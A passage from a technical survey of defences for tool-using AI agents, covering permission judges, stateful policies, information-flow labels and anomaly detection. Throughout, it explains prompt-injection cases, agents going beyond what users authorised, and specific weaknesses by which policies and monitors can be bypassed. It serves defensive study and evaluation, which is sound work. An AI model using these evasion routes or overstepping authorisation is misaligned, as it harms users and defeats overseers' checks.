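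This design would need changes to suit payments. A judge given only the request "Pay the Acme invoice" and a transfer to the account ending 0264 could not determine whether the account number came from the supplier register or a stranger's email.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds later tests. The published rates are:

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
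|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees | Not measured | 0.4% |
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 17% | Not measured |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not measured |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study with paid testers (August 2026) | 11% | Not measured |
| Artificial attacks by Apollo Research, after improvements (August 2026) | 7%, down from 12% | Not measured |

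The 17% figure is the most relevant to ordinary use because it comes from real sessions, but it is based on 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the judge had identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" some proposed changes has not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

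In the August study, the testers themselves caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and they did worse as sessions went on. They may have been less careful than people protecting their own projects, because mistakes in the test environment had no consequences for them. Even so, the comparison shows that a person clicking through many requests provides little protection.

In another August test, none of 720 planted attacks succeeded against Claude models with auto mode. This is weak evidence that the judge stops attacks, because on average only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode. Anthropic also gave the judge more information, such as whether a code repository is public. The August article doesn't include a new false-alarm rate, so it's unclear whether the lower miss rate came with more interruptions.

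Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Fixed rules remain useful alongside the judge. According to Anthropic's documentation, rules that deny an action apply in every mode.

### Stating what the user authorised

An outside test found the same weakness in several products. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the judges in Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Qwen Code on recorded actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The judges missed 67%, 92% and 80% of these actions, respectively. These results are much worse than Anthropic's figures, but the samples were small. Claude Code's included only 24 such actions, and the paper also gives a lower count of 10 misses for it.

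Giving the judges an explicit statement of what the user had authorised reduced misses to 8% for Claude Code, 20–26% for Codex and 20% for Qwen Code. It also reduced false alarms, from 42% to 2% for Claude Code. Switching to a stronger model reduced misses only for Claude Code, and only because the stronger model refused to answer and Claude Code treats a missing answer as a block.

*Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests judges on pairs of cases that have the same action and differ only in authorisation. Three judges ruled correctly on both cases in 4, 20 and 23 of 24 pairs. A company considering a judge model can run a similar test on its own agent, for instance by submitting the same payment once with a request to pay Acme and once with a request to summarise the mailbox.

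For payments, the company could avoid much of the interpretation by having the clerk choose Acme and order 5530 from a list instead of typing "pay the Acme invoice". Code could then fill in the registered account and the maximum amount without using a model. Typed requests would still need a generated policy or a judge, and some would be too vague for either.

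## Checking each action against what came before it

Suppose the clerk asks the invoice agent to "refund the customer who paid us last week". The request contains no name, account number or amount, and the agent can find them only in the bank's list of transactions. A policy that is written beforehand and checks each call alone therefore can't specify the payee or the amount. Progent would let a model rewrite the policy after reading the list. A stateful policy doesn't need rewriting because it can refer to a result that doesn't exist yet, with a rule such as "pay only an account that paid us in the past week, according to the list".

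Other failures also can't be seen in a single call. The AWS post *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes an agent that looks up a customer and then sends money to an account number it made up. Another keeps trading after exceeding a risk limit, and a third both approves and denies the same insurance claim.

A stateless policy tests only the proposed call c. A stateful policy also uses the history h, the sequence of earlier calls and their results:

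h = (c₁, r₁), (c₂, r₂), …, (cₙ, rₙ)

One way to write such a policy is to describe the set L of all acceptable sequences for a task. The system then allows c if at least one sequence in L begins with h followed by c. For the refund, every sequence in L is a look at the transactions followed by one matching payment, so none begins with a payment or contains two.

### History rules at a gateway

AWS sells a gateway for agents' tool calls that can enforce rules of this kind. When a call arrives, the gateway retrieves the calls and results it has recorded for the session, evaluates each rule, and allows or denies the call. If the call succeeds, the gateway adds it to the record. The agent can't edit the rules or the record.

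The post's example is an agent that trades for a private bank's clients. One rule requires the agent to load the client's profile and then the portfolio before rebalancing. Others limit total trades to $60,000 a session, require human approval for each trade above $25,000, and withdraw trading access after 15 minutes without contact from the adviser.

Two of the printed rules don't do what the post describes. The first should limit trades to portfolios that the client lookup returned, but it compares only the profile numbers in the two calls, so a trade in another client's portfolio would pass if the agent supplied the right profile number. The second, the spending cap, adds up a cost field from price lookups instead of trades. AWS's documentation has a better example, in which a transfer runs only if a balance lookup in the past hour returned the same account number. But if the agent can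 look up any account, an attacker who controls it can satisfy this rule by having it look up the attacker's account first.

According to AWS, the history covers one session, which the customer's software identifies with an ID. A new ID starts an empty history, and the gateway deletes events after 24 hours. If each of the clerk's requests opens a new session, a €10,000 limit per session can't replace the bank's daily limit. A rule against paying an invoice twice would miss a second payment the next day. The payment ledger should therefore record which invoices the company has paid.

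### Sapien's policy language

Administrators write AWS's rules in advance, so they suit limits that apply to every task. Google's Sapien has a language model write a stateful policy for each request, using only the request and the tools' documentation. Tiffany and colleagues based the policy language on regular expressions, a notation for describing patterns in text, with tool calls in place of letters.

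| Element | What it does | Example for the invoice agent |
|---|---|---|
| Order | Requires one call before another | Read the transactions, then pay |
| Choice | Allows either of two calls | Search the register or past payments |
| Repetition | Allows a call any number of times | Open as many invoices as necessary |
| Interleaving | Lets two subtasks advance in any mixture, each in its own order | Make a refund while answering an email |
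| Stored result | Keeps what a call returned | The list of transactions |
| Condition | Tests an argument against a fixed value or a stored result | The payee appears in the list |
| Deferred rule | Leaves a gap to fill during the task | Tasks listed in a particular email |
| Judge question | Asks a model a yes/no question about specific values | Does this email summarise that contract faithfully? |

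In simplified form, the policy for the refund could be:

```
for the request "Refund the customer who paid us last week":

  list_transactions        store the result as "history"
  then send_money, once    if account paid us in the past week, per "history"
                           and amount is a payment from that week, per "history"
```

Sapien makes two model calls to produce a policy, one to draft it and one to correct it against a checklist. The policy's conditions are short Python functions, which Sapien runs on the arguments of each call the agent makes. The agent can see the policy and plan around it. If Sapien refuses a call, it sends the agent the condition that failed.

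Deferred rules are for requests in which the user leaves part of the decision to a document. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to do the tasks on a to-do page. The initial policy allows the agent only to fetch that page and leaves a gap for the remaining rules. After the agent fetches the page, Sapien passes its text to the policy writer as if the user had typed it, and inserts the resulting rules into the gap. Progent checks whether to update its policy after every tool call, whereas Sapien uses outside text to write rules only where the original policy left a gap. The approach assumes that the page is trustworthy, because anyone who can edit it can obtain permission for their own tasks.

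Judge questions cover conditions that code can't test, such as whether an email faithfully summarises a document. The judge receives only the texts it has to compare. An attacker may fool the judge with planted text, but this bypasses only that condition, so the email can still go only to the recipient named in the policy.

Another system, *MENTOR* (2026), combines rules about the order of calls with limits on their arguments. When it blocks a call, it tells the agent which call has to come first or how to correct the arguments.

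### A refund, step by step

Sapien converts the policy into an automaton, a set of states connected by permitted calls. The active state shows how far the task has progressed, and Sapien keeps the stored results with that state.

Suppose the bank's list shows one payment from the past week, €120 from a customer called Bell, whose account ends in 6602. It also shows a €1 payment from a month ago, which a stranger sent from an account ending in 0264. In the payment's reference field, the stranger wrote an instruction to send all refunds to that account.

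| Proposed call | Decision | Active state afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Waiting for the list; nothing stored |
| Pay €120 to the account ending 0264 | Refused, because the agent hasn't read the list | Unchanged |
| List the transactions | Allowed | Ready to pay; list stored |
| Pay €120 to the account ending 0264 | Refused, because this account paid nothing in the past week | Unchanged |
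| Pay €120 to the account ending 6602 | Allowed | Finished; list stored |
| Pay €120 to the account ending 6602 again | Refused, because no call leads out of this state | Unchanged |

The policy has a weakness because each condition in Sapien's grammar examines only one argument. If the stranger had paid the €1 last week, the stranger's account would pass the first condition and Bell's €120 would pass the second, so Sapien would allow a €120 "refund" to the stranger. A safe rule has to take the account and the amount from the same transaction.

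More than one state can be active at once. Suppose the clerk also asks the agent to email Alice the date of the company's last payment to Acme. Both subtasks start with a transaction search, and the policy doesn't prescribe the search terms, so Sapien can't tell which subtask a search belongs to. It keeps both possibilities until a later call rules one out:

| Call | First possibility | Second possibility |
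|---|---|---|
| Search last week's transactions | The refund has its list; the email has none | The email has its list; the refund has none |
| Search payments to Acme | The refund uses last week's list; the email uses Acme's | The refund uses Acme's list; the email uses last week's |
| Pay Bell €120 | Refund finished; email ready to send | Dropped, because Acme's list contains no payment from Bell |
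| Email Alice the date | Both finished | |

The agent can therefore work in any sensible order, and Sapien still checks the refund against the right list. If Sapien had been limited to one interpretation after the first search, it might have blocked the correct payment.

### Testing Sapien against a hijacked agent

In a typical security test, researchers plant instructions and count how often the agent carries them out. The result depends on both the policy and the model's resistance to attack. Tiffany and colleagues instead assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent, and asked whether the policy allowed any sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. They also assumed that the judge answered every question the way the attacker wanted, and that any deferred rule based on text the attacker could write allowed every tool.

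Each attack instance paired a user's task with an attacker's goal. An attack counted as blocked if the policy forbade a tool that the goal required. It counted as successful if the policy allowed a known attack sequence, or if an adversarial agent found another that worked. The researchers judged the remaining cases by hand.

The evaluation covered 949 instances on the 97 short tasks in AgentDojo and 212 on the 108 long tasks in Toolathlon, which gives agents more than 600 tools across 32 applications. The comparison was a model-written allow-list for each task that permits certain tools with any arguments. Because of the cost, only one model was tested on the full Toolathlon set, and all four were tested on 20 random tasks.

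| Test | Attacks blocked by the allow-list | Attacks blocked by Sapien |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, 949 instances, four models | 82.7–86.8% | 93.2–95.2% |
| Toolathlon, 212 instances, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 32.4% | 64.6% |
| Toolathlon, 40 instances per model, four models | 22.5–35.0% | 62.5–85.0% |

The percentages estimate how much protection the policy provides once the model has failed, which is what a company needs to know about a second line of defence. They can't predict how often attacks on a real agent would succeed, because an agent without a policy would score 0% by this method even if its model ignored every planted instruction.

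The comparison doesn't isolate the value of history, because Sapien's policies limit both arguments and order, while the allow-list limits neither. A test against Conseca or Progent, which also limit arguments, would have better shown how much the stored results and ordering add.

Agents completed slightly fewer tasks with Sapien than without a policy. On AgentDojo, the difference was one to five of the 97 tasks, depending on the model. On the 20-task Toolathlon sample, agents completed 43 of 80 runs with Sapien and 45 without it. Some failures came from wrong guesses about data the policy writer had never seen. For example, a policy required the name "London Luxury Hotel" when the database had "London Luxury". On Toolathlon, the agents recovered from 84% of refusals within one retry. On AgentDojo, an allowed call followed only 31% of refusals, because Sapien had usually blocked the one step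 that would have completed the task.

Delay was the larger drawback. Sapien added 131 seconds (24%) to the average Toolathlon task with Gemini 3.8 Flash, raising it from 548 to 679 seconds. Writing the policy took 148 seconds, but the agent made up some of that time by taking fewer steps. AgentDojo tasks took 66–144 seconds with Sapien, depending on the model, and 12–62 without. In tasks with a deferred gap, filling it took another 74–196 seconds. Code checks took under a millisecond per step, so reusing a policy for recurring requests would remove most of the delay. For example, the invoice agent could keep a template for refunds and fill in the details each time.

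### Why the gap is wider on long tasks

An allow-list can block an attack only if the attacker needs a tool that the task doesn't. A long task needs more tools, and the agent can call each of them with any arguments at any step. For example, an agent that reads interview notes and writes a summary needs permission to write files, and an attacker can use that permission to overwrite other files. Sapien can limit the agent to writing one output file.

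The allow-list also makes the agent fail some tasks, because its policy writer often withholds a sensitive tool rather than allow every use of it. In one AgentDojo task, the allow-list denied email, so the agent couldn't send a reply that was on the user's to-do list. Sapien deferred the decision and then allowed an email only to the person who had sent the list.

The length of the tasks doesn't explain the whole difference. Toolathlon has no attacker goals, so Tiffany and colleagues wrote goals that use each task's own tools and data. These goals are realistic, but an allow-list can hardly block them. Sapien's relative advantage with Gemini 3.8 Flash is also similar on both benchmarks. It lets through about half as many attacks as the allow-list, 6.6% instead of 13.6% on AgentDojo and 35.4% instead of 67.6% on Toolathlon. Most of the remaining attacks depend on the meaning of text the agent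 writes, which code can't judge.

### When an attacker can write part of the history

A history rule needs a record that contains the right facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) tested five general rules on recorded agent runs. Each rule required earlier approval for a type of risky action, such as a deletion or a payment. The rules flagged 70.1% of successful AgentDojo attacks, but also 36 of 123 harmless runs (29.3%). In the banking tasks, they flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs.

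The rules flagged every payment because AgentDojo's records contain no approvals, so the condition "somebody approved this earlier" was never true. These results therefore don't show that history is useless. A company that wants to enforce approvals has to record them as separate events that the agent can't create.

The record also has to come from a source the attacker can't write to. Kekatos and colleagues tested rules about where a payee came from and found that one planted line defeated a simple version in 94–99% of the runs it would otherwise have flagged. For example, a rule that an account number must have appeared earlier in the session would accept one from a stranger's email. When they tied the value to the lookup that produced it, the planted line no longer worked, and the rule flagged no more harmless runs than before. For the invoice agent, it is much better to check that the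 supplier register returned this account for Acme than to check only that the agent has seen the account.

### Labels that follow the data

Provenance tracking applies the same principle to all the data an agent handles. The software labels each item by who could have written it and who may read it, and copies those labels to anything derived from it. The general technique is called information-flow control, which Dorothy Denning formalized mathematically in 1976.

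Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, use two kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and anything derived from both is untrusted. A confidentiality label lists the people who may read an item, and anything derived from two items is open only to people on both lists:

readers(z) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Alice, Bob and Carla may read a price list, and Bob, Carla and Dan may read an order book, then only Bob and Carla may read a summary of both.

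Two rules use these labels. The agent may take a consequential action, such as a payment, only if no untrusted data has influenced the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data. The second rule would have blocked ShadowLeak's web request, because the owner of the attacker's website was not a permitted reader of the user's inbox.

Labels are hard to use with language models because nobody can reliably tell which part of the input influenced the output. The safe assumption is that all of it did, so once the invoice agent has read one email from outside, everything it decides afterwards is untrusted, including a payment the clerk asked for.

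One way round this is to keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions. The software stores the text and gives the planning model only a placeholder, which the model can pass to tools without seeing the contents. If somebody has to interpret the text, a second model reads it in isolation, with no access to tools. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, uses this arrangement. It derives a program from the user's request and then runs it under rules about where each piece of data may go. For the refund, the program might be:

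1. Get last week's transactions.
2. Have the isolated model pick out the payer and the amount.
3. Pay that amount to that payer.

Text planted in a transaction can't add a fourth step, but it might still mislead the isolated model into picking the wrong payer, so a rule must also limit which accounts can fill that argument. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) point out in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, so CaMeL can't handle a request such as "do whatever the finance director's email asks".

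FIDES, Costa and colleagues' system, is more flexible. Its planning model may open a placeholder, but the conversation then becomes untrusted and the rules restrict later actions. FIDES can also limit the isolated model to a yes or no answer, for example on whether an email asks for a meeting. A policy may allow the agent to act on this answer, since an attacker can do little with a single yes or no.

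### The cost of labels that spread

Costa and colleagues tested three agents on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. The table gives the percentage of tasks each completed when there was no attack.

| Tasks | No labels | One label for the whole conversation | FIDES, with labels and hidden text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
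| Messaging | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Using one label for the whole conversation greatly reduces task completion in banking and messaging, where the agent often has to read something and then act on it. Travel results hardly change because the travel rules let most tools run after the agent has read untrusted text, as long as no private data leaks. FIDES recovers part of the loss but still completes only about half of the banking tasks. Many of these require the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the integrity rule is meant to prevent. GPT-4o also sometimes confused the placeholders. FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks with o1, a stronger model, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.

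With the rules switched on, no real attack succeeded against any of the agents, while 152 succeeded against an agent without labels. The comparison favours labels, however, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. A company doesn't know in advance which fields an attacker will use, and an attack could get through any field it wrongly trusts.

Kolluri and colleagues argue that a drop in completed tasks exaggerates how much these checks hinder agents, because companies already require human approval for many actions. In their AgentDojo tests with o3-mini, an agent that asked before every consequential action needed 48.2 approvals across the tasks it completed. An agent that kept one label for the whole conversation and asked only when an action broke a rule needed 32.4, and FIDES needed 18.8. Their system, Prudentia, plans around the rules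 and completed 59.1% of tasks without any approval, compared with 50.1% for FIDES. If an email requests ten actions, Prudentia can also ask the user to vouch for the email once instead of approving each action. But if the user misses an instruction hidden in that email, the agent can carry it out with no further check.

### Labels for single fields

Labels block fewer harmless tasks when each argument of a call has its own label. The invoice agent can then copy wording from a supplier's email into a payment note without letting that email determine which account is paid. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 17 small scenarios. As the labels became finer, the share of harmless tasks the agent could complete rose from 8.3% to 58.3% and then to 100%, and the system still blocked every attack. The researchers supplied perfectly accurate labels,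 so the test supports the principle but not any particular way of producing them.

Context-to-Execution Integrity (CXI) is a more complete system of this kind. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents*, divides data into four classes. Applied to the invoice agent, they are:

- **Trusted data**, such as the clerk's request and the supplier register. It can fill any field for which the policy accepts that source.
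- **Writable data**, such as an email. The agent can read it, but it can't directly fill a field that controls a payment.
- **A typed release**, which is a value from writable data that trusted code has checked for one particular field. An order number from an email could fill the order field once code had found it in the company's records, but it could not fill the account field.
- **Opaque data**, which the agent copies without giving it any power, such as an email quoted in a payment note. If another agent later reads the note, it must treat the text as writable data again.

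CXI also requires permission for the call itself. Even with the correct account and amount, an agent isn't permitted to make a payment that nobody requested, or to make a requested payment twice. Each permission applies to one exact action, and CXI uses it up before the tool runs.

Santos-Grueiro tested CXI in 720 AgentDojo episodes, of which 199 (28%) ended with the task completed safely. Those episodes covered six test conditions, so the 28% is not CXI's own completion rate. In the 204 actions that passed CXI's full set of checks, he found no unauthorised field, effect or call. In a second test, an agent changing a software repository completed its task safely in 231 of 400 episodes (58%). Of the others, CXI couldn't parse the model's output in 73, it had no authorisation for the proposed change in 61, and the change ran but didn't accomplish the task in 35. Again, no unauthorised action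 got through.

"Unauthorised" here means contrary to CXI's policy, so a harmful action that the policy wrongly allowed would not count. Writing such policies takes considerable work. The test policies covered 24 kinds of action with 149 fields, and a first audit found 18 faults, nine of them severe. For example, some fields accepted ordinary text as an approval.

### What order rules and labels each catch

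| What goes wrong | Rules on order and results | Rules on labels |
|---|---|---|
| The agent pays an account taken from a stranger's email | Stopped if the account must match a register lookup | Stopped, because the number is untrusted |
| The agent makes up an account number, with no attacker involved | Stopped by the same match | Missed if the agent has read only trusted data |
| The agent pays an invoice twice | Stopped if the history includes the first payment | Missed, because the data is equally trusted both times |
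| The agent answers a competitor's email and quotes another supplier's prices | Missed, unless a condition or judge question covers the text | Stopped if the competitor is not a permitted reader of the prices |

Labels work best against attackers and leaks. They offer little protection against an agent's own mistakes because, as Tiffany and colleagues note, label-based systems approve any action that untrusted data hasn't influenced. Order rules can catch both attacks and mistakes, but only if the policy writer has anticipated the right sequence and conditions. CXI's single-use permissions would also stop the repeated payment, but they add a rule about history to a label system.

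Costa and colleagues say that their system could easily be extended to check labels and history together. For the invoice agent, the company could add two rules to its checks on the account and amount: the payment ledger must have no earlier payment for the invoice, and text from emails can go only into the payment note. Ordinary code can enforce both rules in every session.

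## Detecting unusual behaviour across sessions

The gateway's rules cover failures that an administrator, or the model writing a policy, has anticipated. Behavioural detection software doesn't need a description of the failure, because it learns what an agent or similar agents normally do and raises an alert when the agent departs from that. In one case, a thief used the Drift chatbot's credential to list every type of record in Cloudflare's Salesforce account. The credential's permissions allowed this, but the chatbot had probably never done it before.

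A baseline, the learned model of normal activity, can give a different result from a rule. If an agent has tried to pay an unregistered account every day for a year, the baseline would count another attempt as normal, but the gateway would still refuse it. The agent's first payment to a newly registered supplier would satisfy the rules and still look unusual. A departure from the baseline is therefore a reason to investigate, but blocking every departure would stop a lot of legitimate work.

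If an attacker has valid credentials and uses the company's own tools in a way that no rule covers, only behavioural detection can reveal the attack. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) applies this claim to all attacks that use such tools and credentials, which goes too far because Okta's address restriction stopped a stolen token that was valid.

### From activity to an alert

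For the invoice agent, detection could work like this:

1. The company chooses features, the facts to measure. These might include payments per day, new payees, refused calls and the share of activity outside business hours.
2. The software learns a baseline. Over 60 working days, the agent made an average of 12 payments a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread) of 3.
3. It scores each new day by its distance from the average in standard deviations. A day with 24 payments scores (24 − 12) / 3 = 4.
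4. It raises an alert if the score exceeds a threshold, such as 3.
5. An analyst investigates and finds, perhaps, that a supplier sent a month's invoices at once.

Scoring one feature at a time misses odd combinations, such as a normal number of payments on a day when the agent opened no mail. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* also uses an Isolation Forest, which repeatedly splits the data at random. An unusual hour of activity tends to be isolated after fewer splits than an ordinary one. The study's sequence model learns which event usually follows which, so it could flag a payment that came straight after an email, with no supplier lookup in between. But it uses only the order of events, so it would miss an agent doing the usual steps at ten times the usual speed.

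One baseline may not suit all of an agent's tasks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) compared failed and successful runs of a customer-service agent. Failed runs tended to be longer on airline tasks but slightly shorter on retail tasks, so an alert for long sessions would have helped detect failures only on the airline tasks. The invoice agent therefore needs separate baselines for paying bills and summarising mail.

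### Microsoft Entra's risk detections

Entra ID Protection builds a baseline of each agent's normal activity in Entra and flags agents that behave suspiciously. Microsoft lists six detections. Four of them could apply to the invoice agent without any finding by an administrator or by Microsoft's threat researchers:

| Detection | What triggers it | A possible harmless cause |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar resource access | The agent tries to reach a system it doesn't usually use | The clerk has given it a new kind of task |
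| Sign-in spike | The agent signs in more often than usual | Invoices pile up at the end of the quarter |
| Failed access attempt | The agent tries to reach a system it has no permission for, and fails | An update left a wrong address in its settings |
| Sign-in by risky user | The agent signs in on behalf of a user whom Entra has flagged | The clerk is travelling |

Of the other two detections, one records that an administrator has confirmed a compromise, and the other that activity matches attack patterns known to Microsoft. Only the descriptions of unfamiliar resource access and sign-in spikes mention a comparison with the agent's own past. The risky-user detection is useful because a thief who has taken over the clerk's account can misuse the agent while it works as usual.

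These detections cover sign-ins and system access, not what the agent does once it has access. If planted text makes the invoice agent send €3,900 to a stranger, the agent still uses its usual bank connection and signs in as often as usual, so none of the four would raise an alert.

An analyst who opens a flagged agent's record can confirm the compromise, which sets the risk to high, or disable the agent. The analyst can also clear the alert with "Confirm safe", which makes the system avoid flagging similar activity in future, or "Dismiss risk", which lets similar activity raise another alert. Dismissing the alert is better if a penetration test caused it, because a real attacker might do the same things later.

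In May 2026 the documentation marked all six detections as "offline", which means Entra calculates them after the sign-in. According to Microsoft's general guide to risk detections, offline detections take up to 48 hours to appear in reports, compared with 5–10 minutes for real-time ones. An alert that arrived two days late could still have helped in the Cloudflare theft, where the attacker waited four and a half days between the first login and the export, but it would be far too late to stop a bank transfer.

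Elsewhere Microsoft says that ID Protection "continuously evaluates" each agent's behaviour. Both descriptions can be accurate, because software can evaluate activity continuously and still deliver each result late. Entra then acts on a result only when the agent next requests a token, which further delays any effect on access. According to Microsoft's *Enable ID Protection and Deploy Risk-Based Conditional Access for Agents*, a Microsoft-managed policy automatically blocks high-risk agent identities, but companies should verify that it is on.

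It is unclear whether all the detections are still offline in December 2026. In October, Microsoft announced a broader feature called Dynamic Agent Risk. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) describes it as combining signals from identity, data, devices, cloud services, networks and the running agent. Bishop's *Microsoft unveils tools to monitor and corral rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that it was in private preview at the time. On 17 November, Microsoft (2026) moved it to preview and called it "one continuously updated view of agent risk". That phrase describes the combined view, which can update continuously even if some of the detections feeding it arrive two days late.

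A customer can check detection timing by having a test agent request access to a system it has never used, then noting how long the alert takes to arrive and the timing value recorded in the log. Microsoft's log format for agent risks has a field for this value, which can be "realtime", "nearRealtime" or "offline", among others.

### Studies of whole sessions

*ADR* (Li, Hu et al., 2026) describes a detection system that had run at Uber for over ten months, covering more than 7,200 computers and over 10,000 agent sessions a day. The system judges each session with language models rather than a learned baseline. It first reconstructs the session from the coding agent's logs, including the user's prompts, the agent's reasoning, and the tool calls with their results. One model screens the session quickly and clears it if it is plainly harmless. Otherwise, a second model investigates and can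 look up a tool's source code, known attack methods and company policies.

The researchers compared ADR with three other detectors on AgentDojo and on their own benchmark, which has 302 tasks averaging 28.5 tool calls each.

| Detector | Uber benchmark: attacks caught, of 42 | False alarms, of 260 | AgentDojo: attacks caught, of 38 | False alarms, of 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADR | 28 | 0 | 38 | 3 |
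| ALRPHFS | 17 | 34 | 32 | 3 |
| GuardAgent | 9 | 30 | 27 | 8 |
| LlamaFirewall | 8 | 40 | 37 | 21 |

The Uber attacks are fairly realistic because Li and colleagues rebuilt them from publicly reported incidents, earlier benchmarks and Uber's own threat intelligence. But they are fixed re-creations, so the results don't show how ADR would perform against an attacker who had studied it. The same team built both the detector and the benchmark, which may favour ADR.

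The test recorded no false alarms on 260 harmless tasks, but with a sample that small, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be as high as 1.1%, or about 110 false alarms in 10,000 sessions. In live use, Uber's analysts classed 34% of alerts as real problems, 17% as real but harmless (mostly the company's own security tests) and 49% as false. Many of the false alarms came from complex sessions, such as work on large collections of code. The live figures don't include a detection rate because nobody knows how many attacks raised no alert.

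ADR's data collector runs once an hour, so leaked credentials had often left the company by the time an alert appeared. Uber therefore added a check that scans prompts for credentials before the coding agent sends them. Of the 212 credentials it flagged, 206 were real. The check matches text patterns and uses no language model. This works well for passwords and keys, but it would not detect a misused tool.

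Other systems learn from sequences of steps. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) trains a small model to judge whether an agent's plan suits its task and whether the steps form a normal sequence. The model takes 32 milliseconds, so it could run before the agent acts, and it was 17–27 times faster than the judge models it was compared with. It caught 86–92% of the bad runs in two outside collections, one from security audits and one from failures in multi-agent systems. Other test cases were good plans that had been artificially altered.

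On test sets with equal numbers of good and bad plans, Trajectory Guard had F1 scores of 0.88–0.94, while standard unsupervised methods scored no higher than 0.69. F1 combines the share of bad plans caught with the share of alerts that are correct. If those two shares are equal, an F1 of 0.94 means false alarms on 6% of good plans, and 0.88 means 12%. At Uber's volume, even 6% would be about 600 false alarms a day.

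Artificial anomalies are common in this research because companies have few recorded attacks. *TrajAD* (2026) also makes its bad runs by altering good ones. Its specialised model beat general-purpose models at finding the altered runs, but an altered step may be easier to spot than one an attacker designed to look ordinary. *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic* (2026) cites an F1 above 0.94 for another system, TraceAegis, but notes that TraceAegis needs labelled templates for each scenario. Such templates might be practical for the invoice agent, which has a handful of recurring tasks, but not for a general office assistant.

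Naagarajan and Streif studied failures without an attacker, in which the agent gives up or does the wrong thing but reports no error. Their detector uses the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes before choosing each step. It scores a step by its distance from the average step in successful runs:

z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d

Here h is the list of d activations at that step, and μ and σ are their averages and standard deviations in the successful runs. The run gets the score of its most unusual step. A company that rents a model through an online service usually can't use this method because it can't see the activations.

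Naagarajan and Streif tested 660 simulated airline and retail runs, of which 64 were successes usable for the baseline. They measured the probability that a failed run would score higher than a successful one, where 0.5 is chance. This probability was 0.787 for activations, 0.716 for the number of steps, 0.640 for transcript length, and 0.433 for a judge model. The judge labelled 99% of the runs as failures, so asking a model whether a run went well was no substitute for a baseline. The detector's alert threshold allowed false alarms on 10% of good runs. Naagarajan and Streif recommend using such a detector to rank runs for review.

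### Ten hostile calls in a million

Even a very accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company's agents make one million tool calls a day, of which ten are hostile. The detector catches 90% of hostile calls and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others:

- True alerts: 0.9 × 10 = 9
- False alerts: 0.001 × 999,990 ≈ 1,000

Analysts receive about 1,009 alerts a day, and fewer than one in a hundred is real. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), a study of how to find unapproved agents on company computers, estimates that each false alarm takes an analyst a few minutes. At five minutes each, the alerts would take 84 hours a day, which is full-time work for more than ten people.

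Catching every hostile call would add only one true alert, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.01% would remove 900 false ones. When attacks are rare, buyers should therefore ask about false alarms first. They should ask for the rate per call or per session, because vendors can make a detector look precise by testing it on data in which half the cases are attacks.

Uber's 34% is much better than one in a hundred partly because Uber's most frequent real problem was leaked credentials, which Li and colleagues say are relatively common. Li and colleagues describe most other kinds of attack as exceedingly rare, so the 34% can't be used to estimate what share of alerts about a hijacked agent would be real.

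Analysts can also review sessions instead of single calls. Suppose the million calls come from 25,000 sessions of 40 calls each, and the ten hostile calls come from two sessions with five each. The effect of grouping depends on how the false alarms fall:

| What analysts review | Items a day | Hostile items among them |
|---|---|---|
| Every alert | 1,009 calls | 9 |
| Every session with an alert, if false alarms are scattered at random | About 983 sessions | 2 |
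| Every session with an alert, if false alarms come in bursts of ten | About 102 sessions | 2 |
| Only sessions with at least two alerts, if false alarms are scattered at random | About 21 sessions | 2 |
| Alerts that pass a second check | About 58 calls | 8 |

Requiring two alerts works well against scattered false alarms but not against bursts of them, because each burst contains at least two alerts. It would also miss an attack that needs only one call, such as a fraudulent payment. The company could apply the two-alert rule to data lookups and review every alert about a payment.

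The last row assumes a second check that keeps 90% of the true alerts and 5% of the false ones, so the two stages together catch 81% of hostile calls. ADR's results show a similar trade-off. When every session went straight to the slower model, it caught about 80% of the attacks with two false alarms. Adding a quick screen first reduced the share caught to 67%, but it eliminated the false alarms and was cheaper.

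A second check needs information that the first one lacked, or it will tend to repeat the same mistakes. *ProvAgent* (2026) compares each suspicious program or file with the most similar one on record and with harmless ones of the same type. Under its instructions, a difference counts as an anomaly only if the differing behaviour itself looks suspicious. For an unusual payment, the second check could use the supplier register and the order.

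### New and changing agents

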